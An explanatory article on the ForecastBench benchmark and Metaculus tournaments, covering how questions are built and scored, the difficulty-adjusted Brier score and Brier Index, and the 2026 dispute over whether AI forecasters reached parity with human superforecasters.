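In one dataset question, forecasters estimated how likely it was that the average temperature in Abbeville, a town in northern France, would be higher on a given future date than on July 21, 2024, the day forecasts were due. The program can reuse this template for any weather station and any round. It gets the temperatures from DBnomics, a collection of public statistics. The other dataset sources are ACLED, which counts protests and armed conflicts; FRED, which has economic data; Yahoo! Finance,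 for share prices; and Wikipedia, for things like chess ratings and swimming records. One ACLED question from September 2025 was whether the Philippines would have more riots than usual in the 30 days before December 27.

A market question needs one forecast, while a dataset question needs eight, for dates 7, 30, 90, 180 and 365 days and three, five and ten years after the due date. Some dates are much easier to forecast than others. For the Abbeville question, a forecaster could safely answer close to 0% for January 17, 2025, because France is colder in January than in July. The July 2025 date was closer to even odds. The best clue was whether July 21, 2024 would be warm for the time of year, but the reading supplied with the question, 17.95°C, was from nine days earlier.

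In *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* (2026), the Forecasting Research Institute acknowledges that language models may have an advantage on dataset questions, which mostly involve looking up data and calculating base rates. Market questions more often require judgement about one-off events, so the Institute considers them in some ways a better test of human-like forecasting skill.

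### From the question bank to a round

The program draws its questions from a question bank, which held 6,435 questions when Karger and colleagues published their paper in 2025. Half of them came from ACLED, which collects data on events such as riots and battles. To keep these questions from dominating the benchmark, the program aims to draw an equal number from each source and to spread them evenly over topics within the source. The numbers can't be exactly equal because some sources have too few questions. Four market sources sharing 250 questions would have to supply about 62 each, but one of them, the RAND site, had only 18 in the bank.

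The Institute named the same nine sources in July 2026 as in 2024, but the question batches have changed. The original batches had 1,000 questions, half of them combinations of two other questions. Forecasters gave four probabilities for each combination: that both events would happen, only the first, only the second, or neither. This tests whether a forecaster understands how events are connected. For example, a record high for the US stock market is probably unrelated to Spain winning the World Cup but is closely related to whether there is a recession. A combination of two dataset questions needed 32 forecasts, four for each of the eight dates, and Karger and colleagues put the total for a full entry at about 11,250. Current rounds have 250 market questions and 250 dataset questions, and the Institute's descriptions of them no longer mention combinations. A full entry now needs at most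 2,250 forecasts.

Bastani, Kučinskas and Reynolds describe the timetable in *Put your AI forecaster to the test on ForecastBench*. The program draws the questions ten days before the due date and publishes them at midnight UTC, when the due date begins. Teams have until the end of that day to submit. The short window leaves them less time to game the system, and the researchers originally chose 1,000 questions partly so that nobody could answer them all by hand in a day.

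### The people of July 2024

The July 2026 comparison uses human forecasts from July 2024. The researchers asked members of the public and superforecasters 200 of that month's questions, none of which were combinations.

For the public survey, the researchers recruited 500 people through Facebook advertisements and Prolific, a website for finding paid survey participants. The recruits first took a short survey with forecasting and comprehension tasks. The researchers excluded people whose responses looked suspicious, for example because they answered too quickly or many submissions came from the same internet address. The others received $10 for a one-hour survey of 20 questions chosen at random from the 200, which left three minutes per question. They had to write down their reasons for each answer and, for dataset questions, give a separate probability for each date. Every question got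 at least 40 responses, and the average was 49.

The 39 superforecasters had much better conditions, with nine days and a guaranteed $1,000, plus bonuses for accuracy. Each first answered 20 random questions alone. From about halfway through, they could see each other's forecasts and reasons, discuss them, and answer more questions. Every question got at least three forecasts, and the average was eight. Their assigned questions alone would have produced an average of about four, so roughly half the forecasts were on questions the superforecasters chose themselves. This presumably helped, if they chose ones they knew something about.

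For each group, the researchers took the median forecast on each question. The "superforecaster median" on ForecastBench is therefore typically the median of about eight of the 39 superforecasters, and sometimes of only three. The gap between the superforecasters and the public can't be attributed to talent alone, because the superforecasters had more time, more money and the chance to compare notes. But the public median included about six times as many people, so more of their individual errors should have cancelled out.

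### What the models were told

Every question comes with a "freeze value", recorded on the day the program draws the batch. For a market question, this is the crowd forecast, such as the 48% for the bananas. For a dataset question, it is a recent figure, such as the temperature in Abbeville.

In 2024 the researchers ran 17 models with different amounts of help. In the simplest version, a model saw the question and its background and had to reply with a number. In another, it first had to list reasons for yes and for no, rate their strength, and consider whether it was overconfident. Some versions added summaries of news articles, the freeze value, or both. The researchers also ran three models with three prompts written by superforecasters and combined the nine forecasts into one. The most accurate models were all given the crowd forecasts for market questions.

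People also had the crowd forecasts. In *The Copier Line*, an independent analysis of ForecastBench's public code and data, Dominus (2026) found these forecasts, called freeze values, attached to all 90 market questions in the human set. One superforecaster wrote that the market price of 36% seemed about right. On market questions, the superforecasters and the best models of 2024 therefore both started from a crowd's opinion and competed to improve on it.

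By October 2025, the Institute had stopped giving news to the models it entered. Outside teams can let their models search for anything, including the latest market price, which is about ten days more recent than the freeze value.

### Questions without an answer yet

The banana question may stay open until the end of 2034. Under the rules in Karger and colleagues' paper, ForecastBench scores open market questions against the previous day's crowd forecast. If a model says 30% and the crowd says 48%, the model scores (0.30 − 0.48)² ≈ 0.03. Once the question resolves, the real outcome replaces the crowd forecast, and the model's score becomes 0.09 if the answer is no or 0.49 if yes.

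The researchers defend this by arguing that crowd forecasts tend to move towards the truth as the resolution date approaches. Until a question resolves, however, the method favours forecasters who agree with the crowd. A forecaster who copied the 48% would have a perfect score of 0 until the crowd moved, then a score of 0.23 or 0.27 once the question resolved. Someone who rightly disagreed with the crowd would score badly until the crowd moved towards their view. This probably explains why the superforecasters' market score worsened from 0.051 in the 2024 preprint by Karger and colleagues to 0.074 in the published version, although nobody had changed a forecast. More of the questions had presumably resolved by then.

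ForecastBench seems to have stopped counting open questions on its main leaderboard. In August 2026, Dominus reproduced the superforecasters' published market score using only the 57 of their questions that had resolved. Leaving out open questions introduces the flaw that Paleka and colleagues found in backtests. The banana question, for example, can resolve early only if Cavendish exports collapse, so counting only resolved questions favours forecasters who lean towards yes. The effect on ForecastBench may be small because most market questions have much nearer deadlines, but nobody seems to have measured it.

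Dataset questions have no crowd forecast to stand in for the outcome, so ForecastBench scores them only after their resolution dates have passed. The program rechecks the answers against the latest version of the data, so a statistical office's revision can turn a correct forecast into a wrong one.

When a model skipped a question, the original rules filled the gap with 50% for dataset questions and with the crowd forecast on the due date for market questions. The researchers admitted that the second rule might look too generous, but they chose it so that teams couldn't gain an advantage just by copying prices from the market websites. On the human question set, a model that left every market question blank would have scored 0.073, better than the superforecasters' 0.074. According to Dominus, the program now fills all gaps with 50%, and a model must answer at least 95% of the questions to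 appear on the leaderboard.

### The difficulty adjustment

The superforecasters answered questions from July 2024, and a model released in 2026 answers different ones, so their plain Brier scores aren't comparable. Bastani and colleagues therefore introduced a difficulty-adjusted Brier score in 2025. In the scoring code, as Dominus explains it, the adjusted score on market questions is

average of [(f − o)² − γ] + C

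where f is the forecast, o is the outcome and γ is the difficulty of the question. C is the average difficulty of all the market questions in the pool. Adding it to everyone's score brings the numbers back to the familiar scale without changing the order.

On the main leaderboard, the difficulty of a market question is the market's own Brier score, γ = (m − o)², where m is the market price on the due date and o is the outcome. A question counts as hard if the price was far from the outcome.

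Suppose the pool has four questions. On the two easy ones, the market gave 90% to an event that happened and 10% to one that didn't. On the two hard ones, it gave 60% and 40% to events that happened. Dora answers only the easy questions, with 80% and 20%. Eli answers only the hard ones, with 70% and 50%. The average difficulty of the four questions is 0.135.

| Forecaster | Brier score | Market's score on the same questions | Difference | Adjusted score |
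|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dora | 0.04 | 0.01 | +0.03 | 0.165 |
| Eli | 0.17 | 0.26 | −0.09 | 0.045 |

Dora has a much lower Brier score than Eli, but she did worse than the market and Eli did better, so Eli wins after the adjustment. Subtracting the market's score also removes some of the effect of luck, because an event nobody expected worsens the market's score along with everyone else's.

A forecaster who submitted the due-date market price would have a difference of zero. But the freeze value that ForecastBench gives entrants is about ten days older than the price it compares them with, and somewhat less accurate. On 3,175 questions for which Dominus had both prices, the older one had a Brier score of 0.084 and the newer one 0.077.

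Dataset questions have no market price, so the program estimates their difficulty from the scores of everyone who answered them. It uses a standard statistical model, two-way fixed effects, which treats each score as a sum:

score of forecaster i on question j = αᵢ + γⱼ + error

Here αᵢ stands for the forecaster's general level and γⱼ for the difficulty of the question. The program finds the values that best fit all the scores at once. This works as long as the rounds are linked by forecasters who took part in more than one. Suppose the superforecasters scored 0.08 in 2024 and a new model scored 0.17 in 2026. An older model took part both times and scored 0.10 and then 0.20, so the 2026 questions were 0.10 harder for it. If they were also 0.10 harder for everyone else, the new model would have scored 0.07 in 2024, slightly better than the superforecasters.

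The method assumes that if a question is harder for one forecaster, it is harder by the same amount for all of them. This assumption can fail. For example, the older model may have done worse in 2026 partly because its knowledge was out of date. If that accounts for 0.02 of the difference, the questions were only 0.08 harder, the new model's equivalent score is 0.09, and the superforecasters win. The Institute reduces this problem by excluding models from the difficulty estimates once they are more than a year past their training cutoff. This can't eliminate the problem, because Zhang and Stadie found that models lose accuracy within months of their cutoff.

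A comparison can also run through several other models. GPT-4.5, which OpenAI released in February 2025, had no questions in common with the superforecasters, so Bastani and colleagues describe the relative performance of the two as "fully extrapolated through intermediate models". The company Good Judgment objects to comparisons of this kind in *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)*.

For market questions, the equivalent assumption is that a forecaster's lead or deficit against the market doesn't depend on how hard the question is. Dominus tested this on 423,396 forecasts and found it false. When the market's Brier score is 0.10 higher on one question than on another, the average forecaster's is only about 0.07 higher. The average forecaster therefore compares best with the market on questions where the market does badly, and would gain from a harder set. Dominus estimated that the mix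 of questions the superforecasters received worsened their adjusted score by only 0.0006.

The Institute tested the adjustment on simulated forecasters whose true ability it knew. Dominus reports that the ranking by adjusted score had a correlation of 0.91 with the true ranking, compared with 0.64 for the plain Brier score. This is strong evidence that the adjustment improves the ranking, but weaker evidence about close contests between people and machines, because with a correlation of 0.91, forecasters of similar ability could still be ranked in the wrong order.

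### The Brier Index

Since March 2026, the leaderboards have shown a different number, the Brier Index. Kučinskas, Bastani and Reynolds, in *Making Forecasting Scores Easier to Interpret*, define it as

Brier Index = (1 − √Brier score) × 100%

ForecastBench uses the difficulty-adjusted Brier score in the formula. Unlike with the Brier score, a higher index is better. A forecaster with perfect foresight gets 100%, one who always says 50% gets 50%, and one who is always completely certain and wrong gets 0%. The square root puts the score back into units of probability, so a forecaster with an index of 70% is as accurate as one who gives 70% to everything that happens and 30% to everything that doesn't.

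The index differs from the percentage of questions a forecaster got right. Someone who gave a 51% chance to every event that happened and 49% to every event that didn't would be on the right side every time but have an index of only 51%.

Kučinskas and colleagues originally claimed that the index is strictly proper, like the Brier score. After a reader pointed out the error, the Forecasting Research Institute published a correction. On a single question, the index is 100% minus the distance between forecast and outcome, which rewards rounding forecasts to 0 or 1. ForecastBench takes the square root only after averaging Brier scores over many questions, so the incentive to exaggerate should be tiny. The rankings are unaffected, because a lower Brier score always gives a higher index.

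A more practical problem is that indexes from different dates aren't comparable. In April 2026, the superforecasters had an index of 80.3 on market questions. By August it was 75.6, although their forecasts were two years old and their lead over the market was the same 0.0173. The average difficulty C had risen from about 0.056 to 0.077 as other questions entered the pool. Putting the two values into the formula gives

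April: 1 − √(0.056 − 0.0173) ≈ 80%
August: 1 − √(0.077 − 0.0173) ≈ 76%

Everyone else's index fell for the same reason, so comparing a model's August score with the superforecasters' April score makes the model look further behind than it is.

### Three leaderboards

| Leaderboard | What entrants may use | What counts | When a new entry appears |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | The model alone, without tools or market forecasts | Market and dataset questions | After 50 days |
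| Tournament | Anything, including search, extra training and market forecasts | Market and dataset questions | After 50 days |
| Preliminary | The same as in the tournament | Resolved dataset questions only | After 225 have resolved, typically about 10 days |

The baseline leaderboard tracks how the models themselves improve, and the tournament leaderboard measures how accurate an AI system can be with every available aid. The superforecaster comparison that people usually quote comes from the tournament leaderboard. The two leaderboards also adjust for the difficulty of market questions differently. The market price is a fair benchmark for tournament entrants because they can look it up, but baseline models can't, so the program estimates the difficulty of their market questions the same way it does for dataset questions. The Institute told Dominus that it plans to retire the baseline leaderboard.

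The tournament's overall score weights market questions and dataset questions equally, however many of each have resolved. In August 2026 the superforecasters had 57 resolved market questions and 521 resolved dataset forecasts, counting each date separately, so one market question affected their overall score about as much as nine dataset forecasts.

The 50-day wait exists because early rankings are unreliable. Dominus reports that, in the Institute's analysis, only about 70% of the entries in the top quarter on market questions stay there even after 50 days. The preliminary leaderboard gives an earlier but narrower view of a new system. Ten days after the due date, the only dataset forecasts that can have resolved are those for seven days ahead. After 50 days, the 30-day forecasts have also resolved, as have any market questions that have closed. No three-year forecasts will count before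 July 2027.

In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute announced three changes for that autumn: a new round with superforecasters, updated dataset questions, and questions that forecasters answer with quantiles instead of a probability. For example, a forecaster might give the share price that a company has only a 5% chance of exceeding.

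## ForecastBench results and the dispute over parity

The superforecasters clearly won the first ForecastBench comparison, in July 2024. Karger and colleagues scored them, the public and 17 models on the same 200 questions, counting forecasts up to 180 days ahead. These are the Brier scores, where lower is better:

| Forecaster | Dataset questions | Market questions | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecaster median | 0.118 | 0.074 | 0.096 |
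| Public median | 0.153 | 0.089 | 0.121 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the best model | 0.138 | 0.107 | 0.122 |

The overall score is the average of the dataset and market scores. The superforecasters' lead over both the public and Claude was statistically significant (p < 0.001), and Claude was more accurate than the superforecasters on only 31% of the questions. Claude beat the public on dataset questions but lost to them on market questions. Its prompt included the crowd forecasts, and it would probably have done better by repeating them.

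The best model without the crowd forecasts scored 0.136, and summaries of recent news didn't help. The gap widened when the combination questions were included, with the superforecasters scoring 0.076 and the best model 0.130. The researchers hadn't asked people those questions, so they calculated the human forecasts from people's answers to the two parts, as if the parts were independent. People answering directly could have allowed for any connection between the parts and might have done even better.

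More powerful models tended to forecast better. Karger and colleagues fitted a line to the models' scores against the computing power used to train them, and it reached the superforecasters' level at about 6.5 × 10²⁶ operations. But the 95% interval ran from about 10²⁶ to nearly 10²⁹, which is too wide to be very useful as a prediction.

### The gap narrows

By October 2025 the Institute had introduced its difficulty-adjusted scores, which put the superforecasters at 0.081 and the best model, OpenAI's GPT-4.5, at 0.101. The public median had fallen from second place to 22nd. Bastani and colleagues called the superforecasters' remaining lead modest, since it was smaller than the 0.03 improvement from GPT-4 to GPT-4.5. They also thought their results probably understated what AI could do, because the Institute's own runs used basic prompts and no news.

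In a podcast, the statistician Nate Silver had guessed that AI would need 10 to 15 years to match top human forecasters, and the economist Tyler Cowen had guessed one or two. Bastani and colleagues sided with Cowen. The best models' scores were improving by about 0.016 a year, and if that continued, they would match the superforecasters in November 2026.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters* updated the projection in January 2026, after outside teams had begun to enter. xAI's Grok 4.20 and an entry from the company Cassi tied for second place, 0.017 behind the superforecasters and ahead of the Institute's own runs of GPT-5.

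| Projection made in | Parity overall | Parity on dataset questions | Parity on market questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | November 2026 (December 2025 to January 2028) | June 2026 (November 2025 to April 2027) | March 2026 (March 2025 to December 2028) |
| January 2026 | November 2026 (January 2026 to November 2027) | June 2026 | August 2026 |

The dates in brackets are 95% intervals. Overall parity comes later than parity on either half of the questions, probably because it requires one system that is good at both, and different models led on each half. In October 2025, OpenAI's o3 was the best model on dataset questions and GPT-4.5 was the best on market questions.

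In April 2026 the superforecasters still led on both types of question. Good Judgment emphasized the market questions, on which the superforecasters had a Brier Index of 80.3 (higher is better) and the nearest AI system had 75.8. These convert to Brier scores of about 0.039 and 0.059, so the company said the AI's error was about 50% larger. Good Judgment has a commercial interest in the comparison because it sells superforecasters' forecasts to governments and companies.

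The conversion is correct, but the percentage depends on the average difficulty that the scoring program adds to everyone's score. With the average from August 2026, the same two performances would score about 0.060 and 0.079, and the AI's error would be only a third larger. The gap between them stays at 0.020. The April figures also imply that the best AI system was still about 0.002 worse than the market price on the due date.

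### The July announcement

In early July 2026 Scott Alexander published *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* on his blog Astral Codex Ten. The Forecasting Research Institute responded later that month by announcing that AI had probably reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench. Cassi's system led the tournament leaderboard, followed by entries from xAI and Google DeepMind, and none of them differed significantly from the superforecasters in overall score.

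| Entry | One-sided p-value against the superforecasters |
|---|---|
| Cassi | 0.41 |
| xAI, two entries | 0.16 and 0.15 |
| Google DeepMind | 0.14 |

The superforecasters were slightly ahead of Cassi's system, but Cassi's p-value means that if the two were equally accurate, chance alone would give the superforecasters a lead at least this large 41% of the time. *AI reaches human superforecaster range*, a post by Lightning Rod, a company that enters the contest, ranks the superforecasters first overall on July 6, with a Brier Index of 69.3.

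On market questions alone, Cassi had overtaken the superforecasters. The Institute said no model had done this before, though it noted in a footnote that an anonymous entry was also ahead. It said AI systems had already matched the superforecasters on dataset questions in May. On the preliminary leaderboard, which counts only dataset questions, 17 entries now ranked above the superforecasters, and the company Torchcast held the top three places.

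The projections therefore turned out fairly well for each type of question. For the overall score, the Institute had projected when the trend in AI scores would reach the superforecasters' score. In July, it announced only that it could no longer detect a difference between the two. A gap normally becomes undetectable before it closes, and this happens sooner when the measurements are noisy.

### What a non-significant difference means

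A small contest may show no significant difference even when one competitor is much better. The Institute says in its announcement that its results are "more consistent with superforecaster parity than with outperformance", and that the confidence intervals of many entries overlap substantially. This is a fair description, but the same intervals are also consistent with a real human lead. A one-sided p-value of 0.15 means an entry was about one standard error behind, so the xAI and DeepMind results are weak evidence that the superforecasters were better.

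The 2026 comparison is also less sensitive than the 2024 one. In 2024 everyone answered the same questions, so when a surprising event hurt everybody's score, most of the effect cancelled out. This is why the superforecasters' lead of 0.026 over Claude could be highly significant. The 2026 systems share no questions with the superforecasters. If Claude and the superforecasters had answered different questions in 2024, and their scores had been as uncertain as Karger and colleagues report, the same lead would have had a one-sided p-value of about 0.05. The difficulty adjustment recovers some of the lost sensitivity by removing part of the luck, but it can't recover all of it.

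Dominus, who writes under a pseudonym, gives figures for August 2026 that show how uncertain the result is on market questions. Cassi's Brier score was 0.0220 better than the market's, with a 95% interval from 0.0055 to 0.0403. The superforecasters' score was 0.0173 better, with an interval from 0.0016 to 0.0354. Cassi was ahead by about 0.005, but combining the two uncertainties gives a 95% interval from roughly 0.029 in Cassi's favour to 0.020 in the superforecasters' favour, which is as large as the human lead Good Judgment called striking in April.

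Researchers who want to show that two forecasters are about equally good have to say in advance how large a difference they would ignore, and then show that the true difference is probably smaller. Schoenegger's team did this in the silicon-crowd study, but could rule out only very large differences. Based on the figures above, a test on ForecastBench's market questions could rule out differences of more than about 0.03, which is larger than the gap between GPT-4.5 and the superforecasters in October 2025.

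### The superforecasters of 2024

Good Judgment's *Not So Fast*, published about a week after the announcement, objects that the human forecasts are two years old. The superforecasters' score comes from nine days in July 2024, while AI teams keep entering new systems. The Institute had already acknowledged the main point in its announcement, which says that the comparison relies on a statistical extrapolation that becomes less reliable over time. It planned a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026.

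An old human score is still usable if the adjustment for difficulty works. On market questions, the adjustment compares each forecaster with the market prices at the time. The superforecasters beat the prices of July 2024, and Cassi beat those of 2026. If prices have become more accurate since July 2024, for example because traders now use AI, Cassi's lead over the market is more impressive, and if they have become less accurate, the superforecasters' lead is. ForecastBench's average market error rose during 2026, but this doesn't show that prices became less accurate, because the questions may have become harder.

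Good Judgment also says the superforecasters worked largely alone and updated little, although they forecast best in teams. This is only partly right, since they could compare notes for about half of the nine days. But they weren't in established teams and didn't have the weeks or months that a client might give them to follow a question. Good Judgment says even its most basic commissions use at least 16 superforecasters per question, compared with an average of eight on ForecastBench. A better-organised human team would probably have scored better, though nobody knows by how much.

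Superforecasters could also do better now because they can use AI. *AI forecasting in 2026*, a research review by Metaculus, cites an experiment with 991 people in which help from GPT-4 Turbo, a model from 2023, made forecasts 24% to 28% more accurate. The gain may be smaller for experts. Still, whoever runs a new human round will have to specify whether the superforecasters can use AI, and if they can, the round will no longer measure unaided human judgement.

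A reader of Bastani and colleagues' work made the opposite complaint, that comparing one model with the median of a crowd of superforecasters is unfair. The objection was reasonable for GPT-4.5's 2025 results, but it applies less to the leading systems of 2026, since Cassi's system combines the forecasts of several models.

### Which questions favour machines

Half of the overall score comes from dataset questions, and the Institute agrees that language models may have an advantage on these. Good Judgment argues that nobody would hire superforecasters to predict next month's temperature in a given town, because weather models exist for that. It adds that AI developers now know the templates and data sources and can prepare for them, whereas the superforecasters in 2024 saw the questions for the first time.

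The advantage is partly forecasting skill, however. A program that looks up forty years of temperatures for every town has a better basis for its forecasts than a person who doesn't have time to. Telling the Future estimates that a model can do research in half an hour that would take its author a week. He now considers judgement less important than he used to, because people often use it in place of analysis they don't have time to do. But a win on these questions is weak evidence of skill at forecasting wars, elections or anything else without a long series of past data.

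This is why the Institute emphasized Cassi's lead on market questions. Good Judgment replied that many of these are "dataset questions in market clothing". The Institute's own examples included whether Lionel Messi would score more goals than Cristiano Ronaldo at the World Cup and whether July 2026 would be the warmest July on record. The July question is very similar to the dataset questions about temperature. The Messi question can be settled from a sports database, but forecasting it also requires judging two ageing players' fitness and their teams' chances, so it seems a poor example of Good Judgment's point.

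Many market questions are also nearly settled when ForecastBench includes them. Dominus found that about half had a price within five percentage points of 0% or 100%. On a question with a price of 2%, forecasts of 2% and 4% will get almost the same Brier score unless the event happens. Forecasters therefore have most of their opportunity to show skill on the other half of the questions.

Both types of question have yes-or-no answers, and few questions with distant dates have been scored. Good Judgment says most of its clients need a full range of possible outcomes with reasons, and often need help deciding what to ask. The Institute agrees that ForecastBench covers only part of forecasting. It has separately tested AI on conditional questions, such as how a Democratic election win would change the chance of a stock market crash. According to Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda*,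 written in November 2026 after conversations with the Institute's staff, the systems of about a year earlier did significantly worse on these. The staff thought current systems had improved but were still behind top superforecasters.

### Early leads and lucky winners

In March 2026, four Google DeepMind entries ranked above the superforecasters on the preliminary leaderboard, and people cited this as proof that AI had caught up. By mid-April, after more questions had resolved, three of the four had dropped below the superforecasters. Good Judgment concluded that the earlier result was noise.

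The Institute nevertheless expects many of the 17 entries that were ahead in July to stay ahead on dataset questions, because early rankings on those questions held up well in its own analysis. The April reversal is a reason for caution, although entries close to the superforecasters' score can easily move a few places even if their own scores barely change. The earliest preliminary scores depend entirely on seven-day forecasts, whose outcomes are correlated. For example, if share prices rise sharply that week, every entry that leaned towards a rise gains on dozens of questions at once.

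In a survey that the Institute published in February 2026, the median superforecaster expected AI to beat the ForecastBench baseline by 2028, the median expert by 2030 and the median member of the public by 2033. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* points out that many of the superforecasters who expected an early AI win also thought that it wouldn't mean much. One reason they gave was that so many systems enter every two weeks that one will eventually beat the superforecasters by chance.

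If 20 entries were each one standard error worse than the superforecasters, each would still have about a 16% chance of ranking above them. If the entries' chance errors were independent, there would be a 97% chance that at least one would do so. It is harder to explain 17 entries ranking above them at once by chance, but the errors are not independent. The entries are scored on many of the same questions, and some come from the same team. All are also compared with one superforecaster score, so bad luck for the superforecasters in July 2024 would improve every AI system's standing against them.

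The Institute guards against lucky scores mainly by waiting 50 days before adding an entry to the tournament leaderboard. It also warns that results may shift as more questions resolve. A longer record reduces the effect of luck, but the top entry's score will still overstate its ability somewhat on average, because the entry was picked for having the best score.

### Copying the market

Tournament entrants can see a market forecast for every market question, so they can do well on these questions without any skill by repeating it. Bastani and colleagues found that GPT-4.5 nearly did this, as its forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the market prices in its prompts. It gave exactly the market price on 26 of 122 questions, and half of its forecasts were within half a percentage point of the price. This probably explains why a model from February 2025 still ranked first on market questions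 in October, ahead of several newer models.

Dominus measured how much the prices help. The Institute runs its own models twice on the same questions, with and without the market price in the prompt. Without the price, the typical run had a Brier Index of 51.5 on market questions, hardly better than the 50 for always answering 50%. With the price, it had 68.1. Simply repeating the price would have scored 70.9, so most of these models would have done better by copying it. The models also had no news or search tools, so the 51.5 doesn't show how well AI can forecast without market prices.

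Good Judgment suspects that the leading systems copy too, and complains that the July announcement didn't discuss this. The name of Cassi's January entry, "ensemble_2_crowdadj", suggests that the system adjusted its forecasts using the crowd's. Some anonymous entries in the top 30 were also very close to the market. One was within half a percentage point of the price on 67% of questions, and another on 58%. But such closeness doesn't prove copying, because half of the prices were near 0% or 100%, and competent forecasters who had never seen those prices would often agree with them.

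Copying market prices can't explain Cassi's lead over the superforecasters, though. In August 2026, Cassi had a Brier Index of 76.6 on market questions, compared with 75.6 for the superforecasters. Copying the price supplied with each question would have scored about 70.9, and copying the more recent price from the due date, if a forecaster could somehow have done so, would have scored 72.3. Cassi must therefore have done something useful beyond copying or been lucky. The superforecasters also had the prices in 2024, so AI systems weren't the only ones with this advantage.

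Good Judgment also cites a Financial Times test that compared an AI system's forecasts of US interest rate decisions since November 2024 with the markets' forecasts. The test was a backtest, although the newspaper controlled for the model's training cutoff. The system did about as well as the market, and its explanations for two of the meetings show that it relied on market prices. Before the September 2025 meeting, Good Judgment's superforecasters gave a rate cut a 100% chance, while the market was in the low 90s. The cut happened, but the difference between their Brier scores was less than 0.01, and a single meeting is little evidence of who forecasts better.

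### Does anyone beat the price?

Dominus tested which forecasters improve on the market price rather than just copy it. He used 527 entries, including the superforecaster median, each with at least 50 resolved market questions. For each entry, he averaged the difference between its Brier score and the market's, then drew 2,000 random samples from its questions to see how much that average would vary by chance.

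With 527 tests, some entries will seem to beat the market by luck. Most entries were clearly worse than the market, so luck was unlikely to put them ahead, but 90 might have been about equal to it. If all 90 were exactly equal to the market, about two would still appear significantly better than it in an ordinary test. Cassi (p = 0.004) and the superforecasters (p = 0.017) were the only two that did.

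Dominus then applied a standard correction, the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, which sorts the p-values from smallest to largest. It compares the first with 0.05/527, or about 0.0001, the second with twice that, the third with three times that, and so on. A p-value of 0.004 could pass only if more than 40 entries had done at least that well. After the correction, no entry reliably beat the market and 442 reliably lost to it.

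Dominus describes the test as a comparison with the price that forecasters were shown, but the calculation uses the more accurate price from the due date, which makes the test harder to pass than the one he describes. If Cassi's lead over the older price is larger by the average difference between the two prices, about 0.008, and is about equally uncertain, its p-value falls to roughly 0.0005. This is much closer to the threshold of 0.0001 for a single winner, but still above it. The test therefore doesn't settle whether entrants improved on the price in their prompts.

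The correction also depends on Dominus's choice to test winners and losers separately. If he had put all 527 entries in one list and tested for a difference in either direction, the hundreds of clear losers would have raised the threshold to about 0.04, and both Cassi and the superforecasters would probably have passed. His choice is still better for this question. A combined list allows about 5% of its findings to be false, or 22 of some 440, and the two winners could easily be among them.

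The procedure also used only 2,000 samples, so the smallest p-value it could produce above zero was 0.0005, and even an outstanding forecaster could hardly have passed alone. This didn't affect Cassi's result, since more samples wouldn't have lowered its p-value from 0.004 to 0.0001. More seriously, the method treats the questions as independent. If they are correlated, the real uncertainty is larger and both p-values are too small.

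Dominus argues that Cassi and the superforecasters should be judged without the correction, because other people had singled them out before he ran his test. This is right for the superforecasters, whom Karger and colleagues chose as the human standard in 2024, before anyone knew how they would score. The superforecasters' p-value of 0.017 is therefore moderate evidence that they improved on the market, though it is based on 57 questions from a single round.

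The argument doesn't work for Cassi. The Institute named Cassi's system in July because it topped the market leaderboard, and Dominus tested it in August on largely the same outcomes, so the test was not an independent check. Cassi's estimated lead over the market is larger than the superforecasters', but the evidence for it is weaker than the p-values suggest. A cleaner test would use only the questions that Cassi forecast after the July announcement.

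*Beyond Brier*, a preprint from June 2026, analysed 25 ForecastBench rounds and found that models added almost nothing to the market price, while superforecasters added far more. This finding agrees with Dominus's results for nearly every AI entry, but the preprint came out before Cassi took the lead.

### The standings at the end of 2026

In the latest dated figures for the market leaderboard, from August 2026, Cassi scored 76.6 and the superforecasters 75.6. Cassi had first moved ahead on June 29. In the latest dated figures for the overall score, from July 6, the superforecasters were still narrowly first. The leaderboard updates every night, so the order may have changed since.

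Results from the new superforecaster round appear not to have been published by December 5, 2026. Alexander wrote in November that AI forecasters now equal or beat top humans on questions like ForecastBench's, but he gave no results from new human forecasts. In a separate contest where people and bots do answer the same questions, *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) found Metaculus's Pros ahead of the best bots, but by a margin far too small to be significant.

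Good Judgment doubts that another round with the 2024 design would settle much. It prefers a continuing contest in which people and AI systems update their forecasts on questions chosen by decision-makers. Still, repeating the 2024 design would remove the need to extrapolate, because superforecasters and current systems would answer the same questions on the same day. It would also show whether the superforecasters can beat the market again.

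## The Metaculus tournaments: bots against professional forecasters

Metaculus gives bots and Pros the same questions in the same week, so it can compare them without ForecastBench's difficulty adjustment. It has run these tournaments since July 2024, first as AI Benchmarking and since February 2026 as FutureEval. The Pros finished ahead in all six seasons for which Metaculus has published a comparison. They won three of the first four clearly, but their lead in both 2026 seasons was far too small to be significant.

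### How a season works

*Pros Beat Bots, but the Gap is Nearly Gone* (Wilson, 2026), published in September 2026, reports the results of that year's spring tournament. According to Metaculus, 173 bots took part. Outside developers built 111 of them and competed for $50,000, and Metaculus ran the rest. Between January 7 and April 15, the bots faced 327 questions, 30 of which Metaculus later annulled.

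A little over half of the questions had yes-or-no answers, such as whether OpenAI would file for a stock market listing by mid-March. Another 13% were multiple choice, such as where March 2026 would rank among the warmest Marches on record. The remaining 31% were numeric, and forecasters answered these with a probability distribution. For example, the average American gasoline price in April 2026 was $4.103 a gallon, and forecasters scored well if they had put a lot of probability close to that figure.

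A new question opens to the bots every two hours, day and night, and closes after an hour and a half. Metaculus says this spreads the forecasts over all hours. It presumably also keeps developers from correcting their bots' answers by hand, since they would have to get up several times a night to do it.

The Pros get about a third of the questions, chosen at random from each week's list with some adjustments to spread out the work. In spring 2026 this came to about seven a week for ten Pros. They have three days to read and think about each question. The bots answer in the last hour and a half of those three days, and only the forecasts standing at the close count. Both sides therefore face the same deadline, but a Pro who answers on the first day and never updates the forecast may miss nearly three days of news.

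Bots can't see the Pros' forecasts. If they could, a bot could tie by copying the Pros' median, much as some ForecastBench entrants stay close to the market price. The Pros can't see the bots' forecasts either, but they can see each other's and discuss them in the comments. The human forecasts that Metaculus combines therefore come from ten people working as a team.

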